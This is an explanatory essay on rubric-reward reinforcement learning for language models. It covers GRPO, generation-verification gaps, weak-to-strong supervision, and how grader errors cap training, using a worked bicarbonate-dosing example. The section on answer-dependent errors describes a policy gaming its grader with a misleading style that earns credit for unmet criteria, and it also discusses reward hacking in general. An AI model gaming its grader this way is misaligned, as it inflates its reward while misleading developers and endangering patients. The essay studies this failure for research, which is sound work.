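# Can a model trained on rubric rewards surpass the model that grades it?

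## What would it mean for a trained model to surpass its grader?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks that have no answer key. For each prompt, a person or (more often) another language model writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the prompt. A second language model, the grader, checks each answer against the rubric. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned more credit.

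Training on rubric rewards extends an older method that relies on exact checks. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such rewards in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* to raise a model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. No teacher's ability limited that model, because the checker only had to compare its answer with the right number. Medicine and much of science have no such checker. A question about how to treat a patient, for example, can have many acceptable answers and many subtly bad ones. Rubric rewards use a language model as the checker instead, and that model makes mistakes. Whether the grader's limits also limit the model it trains is an open question.

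### From rubric to reward

The basic reward formula comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A prompt $x$ has a rubric of $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and the grader's verdict $c_j$ on an answer $\hat{y}$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is

$$r(x,\hat{y})=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

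which is the share of the available weight that the answer earns. Exact checking is the special case of a single criterion, "the final answer matches the key". In their experiments Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls had a weight of 0.9, with wording that gives the credit to answers that avoid the error.

One prompt in their medical training set is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours for severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. His base deficit, a measure of that excess, is 40 mEq/L. The usual formula multiplies the deficit by body weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, since rapid overcorrection causes its own complications. We can compare two invented answers on four of the rubric's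 criteria. Answer A does the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq, while Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why a partial correction comes first | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | met | not met |
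| Reward | 3.0 available | 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43 | 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.90 |

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in their tests, but the single score doesn't show how each criterion affected it.

### How scores become learning

Most of this work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO has four steps.

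1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. The grader scores every answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Other terms in the formula keep each change small.

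Suppose answers A and B share a group with two more answers, which each have the calculation and the right dose but nothing else, and score 0.67. The group's average is also 0.67, so the advantages are −1.41 for A, +1.41 for B and zero for the other two. The policy moves towards B and away from A. It learns nothing from the other two answers, even though both recommend the right dose. If a lenient grader added 0.1 to every score, the four advantages would not change.

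*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact strength of the update when answers are graded simply right or wrong. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the strength is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With eight answers, that is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when one answer is right, and zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. The paper calculates that, on a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong and so produce no update. Rubric scores take more values, so exact ties should be rarer, but the grader still affects training only through the differences it marks between the policy's own answers.

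The trained model is therefore not necessarily capped at the grader's own level. Guo and colleagues describe the performance of a model that learns by imitation as "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". GRPO gives the model no exemplars to copy, only the grader's scores. Those scores can be wrong in many ways and still be useful, provided they are "directionally correct" (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*). However, the model cannot learn from a difference that the grader cannot detect.

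### HealthBench

Many researchers test trained medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, one for each conversation. A language model generated most of the conversations from types of situation that physicians had listed. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the conversations cover seven themes and five axes of quality, and the rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria. A "Hard" subset contains 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%.

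Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, but a language model decides whether an answer meets them, and its errors affect the score. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the training rewards and scored the trained models on HealthBench. If GPT-4o-mini tends to give answers credit for criteria they don't meet, that leniency could raise both the reward and the test score. Gunjal and colleagues tested their science models on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond, which is less exposed to this problem because the correct options are known.

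### What a grader can be good at

People who ask how good a grader is may mean its answering ability or its grading accuracy. Answering ability is the quality of the answers the grader would write itself. Grading accuracy is how often its verdicts match the truth or a more trusted reference. This accuracy depends on whether the grader has a rubric.

The acidosis case shows how a model can be much better at grading with a rubric than at answering. A model with poor answering ability might stop at 780 mEq. To compare answers A and B without a rubric, the same model must work out for itself that 780 mEq in four hours is too much, which it is poorly equipped to do if it has just made that mistake. With the rubric, it only has to check whether the text recommends about 150 mEq, which takes careful reading but almost no medical knowledge.

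Not every criterion helps the grader this much. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "constitutive" criteria, which contain the knowledge needed to apply them, from "presupposing" ones, which leave the hard judgement to the grader. "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" is constitutive, while "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands" is presupposing and barely helps a grader that does not know the explanation. Most real criteria fall somewhere in between.

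A rubric also passes on its author's mistakes. If 150 mEq were the wrong dose, even a flawless grader would train the policy to recommend it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in grading short answers. Language models that grade without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers, while those that rely only on a reference mark down correct answers that the reference omits.

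How accurately a model grades with a rubric does not seem to depend only on its size or general ability. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares how several models graded answers to 1,000 medical prompts, using the same rubrics, with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-5 agreed with this panel on 92.6% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, agreed on 90.4%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger open model, agreed on only 61.9%. In nearly all of its errors, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit that the panel did not. The panel also consists of language models, so these figures measure agreement with stronger graders and only indirectly measure correctness.

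A grader's accuracy also doesn't settle how useful it is in training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained a higher-scoring policy than a larger grader that writes out its verdicts, and usefulness as a reward did not exactly follow accuracy. One likely reason is that accuracy counts every verdict equally, while training with GRPO depends on whether the verdicts rank the answers within a group correctly.

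### Three claims under one word

"The policy surpassed its grader" can mean that the policy writes better answers than the grader would to the same prompts. This claim about answering ability can be tested by having a third party compare the two sets of answers. For example, the policy has surpassed the grader in this sense if it recommends 150 mEq with sound reasons when the grader on its own would recommend 780 mEq.

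The phrase can also mean that the policy's answers have improved in ways the grader can't detect. For example, two answers could both receive 1.0 because they meet all four criteria in the table, even though only one also tells the doctor to repeat the blood tests before giving more bicarbonate. The reward cannot teach the policy to prefer the more careful answer, so if the policy does come to prefer it, that preference must have carried over from something else it learned. Showing this requires a reference grader, meaning a stronger model or a person that takes no part in training and can detect the difference the training grader misses.

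The claim may instead be about the rubric's author, whose knowledge the grader relies on. Surpassing the author means writing better answers than the author could with the materials the author had, such as a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, the grader was GPT-4o-mini, and two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote the rubrics with access to a reference answer. A policy that wrote better answers than GPT-4o-mini in that setup could still fall well short of GPT-4o with the reference answer. Conversely, when a frontier model applies a rubric by a mediocre author, the policy might surpass the author but remain far below the grader.

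Goel and colleagues give a clear example of the first claim. They trained a model to write research plans and used a frozen copy of its starting version as the grader (self-grading). Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70% of research goals. Since the grader is the same as the starting model, the trained model now writes better plans than its grader would. The result leaves the other two claims open. The model was trained on the grader's scores, so the grader could presumably detect much of the improvement. A model extracted the rubrics from the full text of published papers, and a plan can be better than the starting model's and still be far worse than what the papers' researchers could write.

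A rising training score does not establish any of the three, because the policy is trained on that score, which should rise whether or not the answers improve. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes this point and describes a check in which two models from outside the training loop rate the finished answers without seeing the rubric.

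### Why the ceiling matters

A developer training a small model can replace a weak grader with a stronger one, but the developer of the strongest available model cannot. It can use the same model, an older one, or people, who are far too slow. At 16 answers per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, one pass through the 20,166 prompts of the medical set in *Rubrics as Rewards* would take about 2.4 million verdicts. Guo and colleagues met a related problem with DeepSeek-R1. For general tasks they used reward models, which score answers without an exact check. Longer training with these models risked reward hacking, in which the score rises and the quality does not, so they used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

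Many researchers choose cheap graders even where stronger ones exist, and Mahmoud and colleagues give cost as part of the reason. In *Autorubric* (2026), all the grading for a small training run of 50 steps cost about $12. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidate graders, several of them small, by how well their judgements matched reference judgements on 40 answers from the untrained policy. This tests grading accuracy at the start of training reasonably well, but most of the answers the grader scores will come from a policy that has since changed. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different graders, changing only the grader, and the policies' final scores varied substantially.

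## Why might a grader recognise an answer it could not write?

A grader no stronger than the policy can still improve it, as long as the grader picks out better answers than it usually writes. Many tasks seem to allow this. For example, it is easier to confirm that a word fits a crossword clue than to think of the word. Researchers call the difference between the ability to write answers and the ability to check them the generation–verification gap, and most arguments that a policy can surpass its grader start from it.

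### How to measure the gap

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the gap by letting a model choose among its own answers. The model writes $N$ answers to a prompt $x$ and selects the one it ranks highest, $y_{i^*}$. If $Q(x,y)$ is the true quality of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x,y_{i^*})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x,y)\big]$$

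which is the expected quality of the selected answer minus the expected quality of a single attempt. The true quality has to come from outside the model, either from an answer key or from a reference grader. Motwani and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for this, and found that two small models had a gap in writing short fiction.

Suppose a model recommends the right dose for the acidosis patient in 30% of its attempts, and an answer counts as 1 if the dose is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model now writes two answers and selects one. Both are right 9% of the time and both are wrong 49% of the time. In the other 42% of cases exactly one is right, so the choice matters. If the model picks the right one in 80% of those cases, the selected answer is right $0.09 + 0.42 \times 0.8 = 42.6\%$ of the time, and the gap is 12.6 percentage points. More generally, if the model is right with probability $p$ and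 picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability $a$, the gap for two answers is

$$2p(1-p)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The gap is zero if the model never writes the right dose ($p = 0$), because even a perfect grader would then have no right answer to select. It is also zero if the model chooses at random ($a = 0.5$), and negative if it chooses the wrong answer more often than the right one. With $a = 0.4$, selection lowers accuracy from 30% to 25.8%. In other cases the gain can be large. A grader that always spotted the right dose would raise accuracy from 30% to 94% if it could choose from eight attempts.

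Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced a formal version of the gap in which the writer and the grader can be different models. A policy $f$ writes many answers to each prompt and a grader $g$ scores them. The answers then get new weights that favour high scores, for example by dropping every answer below a threshold. If $J$ is average true quality and $f_g$ is the policy's output after this reweighting, then

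$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

If the policy is then trained to produce answers like the reweighted ones, it improves by at least the gap, minus whatever the training fails to copy. The gap is therefore an estimate of how much one round of training with this grader can achieve. Reinforcement learning can also be described as reweighting answers, with weights that grow exponentially with the score.

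Song and colleagues measured the gap on mathematics problems, using 128 answers per problem. Some weaker models, such as Llama-2 7B, had no gap or a negative one under nearly every grading method, even though they could solve some of the problems. With the policy fixed, a stronger grader gave a larger gap, but with the grader fixed, a stronger policy gave a smaller one because its mistakes were harder to detect. The same trend applies to a frozen grader during training, since the policy keeps improving.

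Song and colleagues also had models repeatedly grade their own answers and train on the ones they accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 7B model's answers also became less varied, and it solved fewer problems than before when given many attempts at each. A gap at the start of training is therefore good evidence that the first steps will help, but weak evidence about where training will end.

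### How a simple check can guide a difficult search

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the gap to explain a puzzle about reinforcement learning. To make a model follow human preferences, developers often train a separate reward model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, then train the policy to earn a high reward. The policy could instead learn directly from the ranked pairs. The reward model contains no information that the pairs lack, so the extra step should not help. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, both methods produce the same policy.

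In practice, training a reward model first does help. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text with and without a reward model, using the same data, starting model and learning algorithm. In the version with a reward model, the policy wrote 25 new summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the policy learned from the best and the worst. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than without the reward model.

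One explanation is that a good check can be much simpler than a good policy. In a maze, for example, a model can check a route just by confirming that it reaches the goal without going through a wall, but to find a route it has to learn which way to turn everywhere in the maze. A limited set of examples may be enough to learn the check but not the turns. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that satisfies the check, and it only has to search among policies that are best for some simple check, which are a small part of all possible policies.

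Two of their results support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. The longer route also had little or no advantage when Swamy and colleagues removed this gap in difficulty. It gained roughly 1 point with two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. It gained nothing when the measure of quality was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the right order. To predict that score, a reward model must in effect memorise the reference summaries, and a model that had memorised them could write them out.

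The evidence comes from one task and fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the best supported of six, not as proven. Their explanation still suggests that a grader without a rubric will be of little use when grading an answer requires knowing the answer, as with ROUGE-L, because grading is then no easier than writing. A rubric changes this by giving the grader a reference that the policy cannot see.

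### Search, facts and taste

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between recognising a good answer and producing one. A computational gap exists where finding a solution takes a long search but checking one does not. A factual gap exists where a model can recognise a fact that it cannot recall. An aesthetic gap exists where a model can tell good work from bad but cannot produce good work.

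Sudoku is a standard example of the computational gap, and Song and colleagues tested it with four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, but keeping only the solutions it judged correct raised its accuracy by 17 points. The 7B version solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Checking a Sudoku grid takes far less work than solving one, but it still takes more careful reasoning than the 7B model could manage.

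Davidson and colleagues tested only the factual gap. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. During training, they asked the models to state the facts and to judge proposed answers. All eight models learned to judge answers before they could state the facts. In most of them, the gap closed with further training. It reopened when the models trained on unrelated facts, because their ability to state the invented facts collapsed while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. A grader might therefore recognise a rare drug that appeared only a few times in its training data, even if it could not name the drug unprompted.

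Commercial models behave similarly with real facts. Asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When Davidson and colleagues showed it scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if the model were shown a right and a wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

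Recognition also has a weakness in fields where knowledge changes. Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to some of their invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then stated the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct. A medical grader with the same weakness could give credit both for a drug's current dose and for one that doctors abandoned years ago.

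The size of the gap between judging and stating facts is hard to interpret, because a model that guesses will be right half the time on yes-or-no questions and almost never on open ones. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap is larger for smaller models. It is 39 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, but that model scored 0% at stating facts and 39% at judging them, which is worse than guessing. It would therefore be useless as a grader of these facts.

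Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and using its own judgement to select among its answers changed this by less than 1 percentage point. Davidson and colleagues suggest that models have met such facts often enough for their abilities to produce and recognise them to converge. The choice of wrong answers may also matter. Davidson and colleagues made wrong basketball scores by altering the real ones by up to ten points, whereas the wrong answers in the trivia test came from the model itself, which presumably found them plausible. In rubric training the wrong answers come from the policy, so if the policy and the grader are similar models, the trivia test is probably the better guide.

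Expert questions usually involve all three kinds of judgement. In the acidosis case, checking the multiplication is a small computational task, the danger of rapid overcorrection is a fact, and the clarity of the explanation is partly a matter of taste. Diagnosis looks more like a search problem, since a doctor has to find one disease among hundreds that explains the symptoms, and checking a proposed disease against them is less work. But a grader can only do that check if it knows the disease's usual symptoms, so much of the advantage of checking in medicine depends on facts, where the evidence for a gap is mixed. A physics derivation is a more favourable case, because the text contains most of what a grader needs to check it.

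### Do judging and solving rise and fall together?

The main evidence against relying on the gap is that models that answer badly also tend to grade badly. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, each with one right and one wrong answer written by GPT-4o. They asked four models to pick the right answer and, separately, to solve the questions. Overall, the models judged about as well as they solved, but the results differed by subject. The table gives the percentages for three of the models.

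| Model | Overall: solving / judging | Mathematics: solving / judging | Coding: solving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 / 56.6 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 / 64.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 / 47.1 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

Some scores are below 50% because a model was marked wrong if it changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. The models were better at judging than at solving in mathematics, as expected from the argument about search problems, but worse in coding. A computer can easily check a program by running it, but a language model that only reads the program has to work out what it would do.

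These models are old, and Tan and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by using only questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. But GRPO training also relies on such mixed results. The test also suggests that models may be worse at grading their own answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude picked the right answer in only 44.8% of them and GPT-4o in 53.9%, although Claude had done better than GPT-4o on the original pairs.

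Later work found the same link across more models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and found correlations between solving and judging of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in coding. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 models, where the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at both stating and judging facts. There could still be a gap between the two abilities, because both can rise together while one stays ahead. But a weak model is a risky choice of grader unless something else, such as special training, makes up for its weakness. In *JudgeBench*, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the right answer in 62% of the original pairs, compared with 41% for the ordinary chat version.

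A correlation across models also leaves open whether a grader must be able to solve the particular question it is grading. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 models and found that the link between solving a question and grading it was usually weak, after correcting for whether the graded answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, and it never reached 0.5. Before the correction, solving the question appeared to matter much more. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had a grading score of 89 out of 100 for questions it could solve and 33 for questions it could not. Much of this difference came from the answers it was grading. Questions that the grader can solve tend to be easier, so other models' answers to them are more often right, and all 11 graders leaned towards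 accepting answers.

Solving a question therefore does not guarantee good grading. Even on MMLU-Pro questions they could solve, strong models such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% when grading other models' wrong answers. Even when the correlation is weak on average, grading some questions can depend entirely on one fact the grader lacks. In the acidosis case, answers with either dose can be fluent and free of arithmetic errors. A grader that has no rubric and does not know the danger of rapid overcorrection will do no better than chance, and the gap disappears however many answers the policy writes. If the grader shares the common mistake and prefers 780 mEq, the gap is negative and training makes the policy worse.

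An answer can sometimes supply what the grader lacks. If it explains why a partial correction is safer, a grader that knows some physiology can check the explanation even if it would not have produced it. The grader's task is then closer to checking an argument than to recalling a fact. But a well-written false explanation may be just as convincing.

One remedy is to have the grader solve the question first and use its own solution as a reference. Lin and colleagues found that this raised the correlation between solving and grading by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it improved grading only for models that could answer more than half of the questions. The remedy could harm a policy meant to surpass its grader, because a grader whose own solution is wrong will reject correct answers.

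### Strong students with weak supervisors

A policy might also surpass a poor grader because it already has the ability it needs, and even a rough indication of what the developer wants is enough to bring it out. This explanation has little to do with the gap. It comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began in 2023 to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which has three steps.

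1. A small model trains on correct labels and becomes the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels new questions, and a larger model (the student) trains on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. A separate copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, which shows what it can achieve with full supervision.

The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{fully supervised model}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

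The value is 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor and 1 if the wrong labels did no harm. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise the much larger Qwen-14B. On science questions, the supervisor was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the fully supervised model 93.4%. The student recovered 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, or 46%. On two reading-comprehension datasets, CosmosQA and BoolQ, it recovered 21% and 4%.

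Lang and colleagues then tested for hidden ability more directly. They trained the student to predict whether it already knew the answer to a question. Where it probably did, it learned from its own answer instead of the supervisor's label, and a further step used those answers to correct some of the remaining labels. The share recovered rose to 65% on the science questions, 35% on CosmosQA and 15% on BoolQ. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, it was 71%, 45% and 41%. These results support the view that the student already knew many of the answers. However, it learned to predict its own knowledge from other datasets with correct labels, so its supervision was not entirely weak. Relying on the student's own predictions can also fail. An earlier method, which strengthens the student's confidence in them, left it less accurate than GPT-2 on BoolQ.

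These experiments are an imperfect guide to training with a rubric. The tasks were all yes-or-no judgements about proposed answers, so the student learned to judge answers rather than write them. It also learned by imitating its supervisor's labels, so it could only become more accurate than the supervisor by failing to copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. This presumably happens because many of those mistakes conflict with what the student learned earlier.

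A policy that learns from a weak grader's scores has no labels to copy, which gives it more opportunity both to surpass the grader and to go wrong. A set of weak labels contains a fixed number of mistakes, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning keeps writing new answers and becomes more likely to write the ones the grader overrates. Imitation also has an advantage when the student lacks the knowledge altogether, because a label can teach it an answer it would never have produced, while a reward can only strengthen answers the policy already writes some of the time.

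## How do grading errors limit what training can reach?

Some grading errors only slow training, while others set a limit that more training cannot overcome. The difference depends mainly on whether the policy can cause the errors by changing how it writes.

### Errors that affect all answers equally

Suppose an answer truly meets a criterion with probability $p$. The grader accepts the criterion at rate $t$ when the answer meets it and at rate $f$ when it does not. The expected verdict is then

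$$t\,p+f\,(1-p)=f+(t-f)\,p$$

The first term, $f$, is the same for every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The remaining term is $p(t-f)$. If $t$ is larger than $f$ and both rates are the same for all answers, a better answer always has a higher expected verdict, so the best answer still has the highest.

For example, if a rubric has ten equal criteria and the grader has $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, an answer that meets $m$ criteria receives $0.9m+0.3(10-m)=3+0.6m$ credits on average. An answer that meets eight criteria averages 7.8 credits, and one that meets six averages 6.6. The errors shrink the true difference of 2 credits to 1.2 and add random variation. If errors on different criteria are independent, the better answer scores higher 68% of the time, lower 14% and the same 18%. Some updates therefore push the policy towards worse answers, which slows learning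 but doesn't cap it, because over many groups the policy still moves towards better answers.

Real graders judge some criteria less accurately than others, so $t$ and $f$ vary between criteria. A criterion with weight $w_j$ therefore has an effective weight of $w_j(t_j-f_j)$. In the acidosis rubric, suppose $t-f$ is 0.2 for the dose (weight 1.0) and 0.9 for the base deficit (weight 0.3). The effective weights are then 0.20 and 0.27, so the policy gains more from meeting the minor criterion. An answer that meets both still earns the most reward. But when the two criteria compete, for example for space in a short answer, the policy may learn to prioritize the wrong one.

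### Errors that depend on how an answer is written

Suppose the policy finds a way of writing that makes the grader accept unmet criteria at a rate of 0.95. For example, it might list several doses of bicarbonate, including 150 mEq, without recommending any, and the grader might count the mention as a recommendation. An answer that meets only five of the ten criteria would then earn $5\times0.9+5\times0.95=9.25$ credits on average.

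| Answer | Criteria truly met | Expected credits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary | 8 | 7.8 |
| Perfect | 10 | 9.0 |
| Misleading style | 5 | 9.25 |

The misleading answer beats the perfect one, so training longer with this grader only makes the policy more likely to mislead it.

A less effective trick can also do harm. If the grader accepts unmet criteria in the misleading style at rate $g$, the answer that meets five criteria earns an expected $4.5+5g$ credits. When $g$ is above 0.66, this exceeds the 7.8 credits expected for an ordinary answer that meets eight. A policy that usually meets eight criteria would then gain by switching styles, even though a perfect answer might earn more. After the switch, each further criterion it meets adds $0.9-g$ credits instead of 0.6. At $g=0.85$ that is only 0.05, so progress almost stops. If $g$ is above 0.9, meeting another criterion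 reduces the expected credit, and the policy learns to meet fewer of them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors, which depend only on whether an answer is right, from systematic errors, which also depend on the question or on features of the answer. In their arithmetic experiments, random errors mostly delayed learning, whereas systematically accepting wrong answers could halt it or destroy the policy's accuracy. The outcome depended on how common the rewarded feature was at the start and on whether answers with it were truly better or worse than average. The grader's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Wrongly rejecting good answers in a particular format did less lasting harm, because the policy could learn to avoid that format.

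### The theory of noisy rewards

Most of the theory deals with random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the grader as a noisy channel with one rate of false acceptance and one of false rejection. If a developer knows both rates, the expected-verdict formula can be turned around. Replacing each verdict $v$ (1 or 0) with

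$$\frac{v-f}{t-f}$$

gives a reward that is right on average. With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, an accepted criterion counts as 1.17 and a rejected one as −0.5, so a criterion that the answer meets averages exactly 1 and one that it does not meet averages 0. As $t-f$ shrinks, the corrected rewards become more extreme and noisier. A second method from Cai and colleagues needs only the rate of false rejections, which another model can estimate during training by rechecking rejected answers.

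*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect graders, notes that both corrections have to be applied after GRPO standardises the scores, because standardisation would otherwise cancel them. Gupta and Joshi also found no test of either correction against errors that a policy can exploit. Both corrections assume constant error rates, so they would not fix the misleading style.

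Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where training with random errors should end. They assume that answers are simply right or wrong, that the error rates are the same for all right answers and for all wrong ones, that each update is small, and that chance variation between groups averages out. They also treat each prompt separately, as a choice among a few ways of answering. If $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are right, then in the simplest case

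$$\frac{dp}{d\tau}=\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\tau$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except $t-f$ is positive, so the sign of $t-f$ alone decides the direction. If $t$ is larger than $f$, accuracy rises towards 100%. If they are equal, the policy drifts at random, and if $t$ is smaller, accuracy falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when $t-f$ is 0.5 as with a perfect grader. By the same rule, even a grader that accepts 99% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones would eventually train a perfect policy, but about 11 times more slowly.

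Real training is finite. When Rad and colleagues randomly flipped the rewards for programming tasks, the policies improved whenever $t$ was above $f$ but still finished behind a policy trained on clean rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, in a similar test on school mathematics, the gap remained even with much more compute.

Many training setups also include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with this penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy as well as the speed. Their result requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1, which is the same condition as $t>f$. If $p_0$ is the starting accuracy and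 $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, each round of training changes accuracy from $p$ to

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\!\left(-\frac{t-f}{\beta\,\sigma}\right)}$$

where $\sigma$ again depends on $p$. We can apply this to a policy that starts at 30% accuracy, with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$. Repeated rounds bring it to about 60% if $\beta$ is 1 and to about 93% if $\beta$ is 0.5. With a perfect grader it would get close to 100% in both cases. At $\beta=0.1$ the loss practically disappears, so random errors create a serious ceiling only when the penalty is strong.

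Gupta and Joshi conclude that exploitable errors matter more than frequent ones, and that the field's largest gap is the lack of a comparable theory for them. Averaging over more graders would remove random errors but not mistakes that the graders share. In one study they review, nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a grader that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share $a$ of the policy's answers, and a share $q$ of the accepted answers are wrong, the policy's true accuracy is $a(1-q)$. If $a$ rises from 60% to 80% during training while $q$ rises from 10% to 40%, the average reward rises by 20 percentage points, but accuracy falls from 54% to 48%.

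Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot detect this from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, the answers and the grader's verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were right. The developer needs some outside information about correctness, such as a person checking a sample of accepted answers. The proof assumes the developer knows nothing else about which answers are right. In practice, someone who reads the misleading answers about bicarbonate might well notice the problem.

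### Where learning runs out

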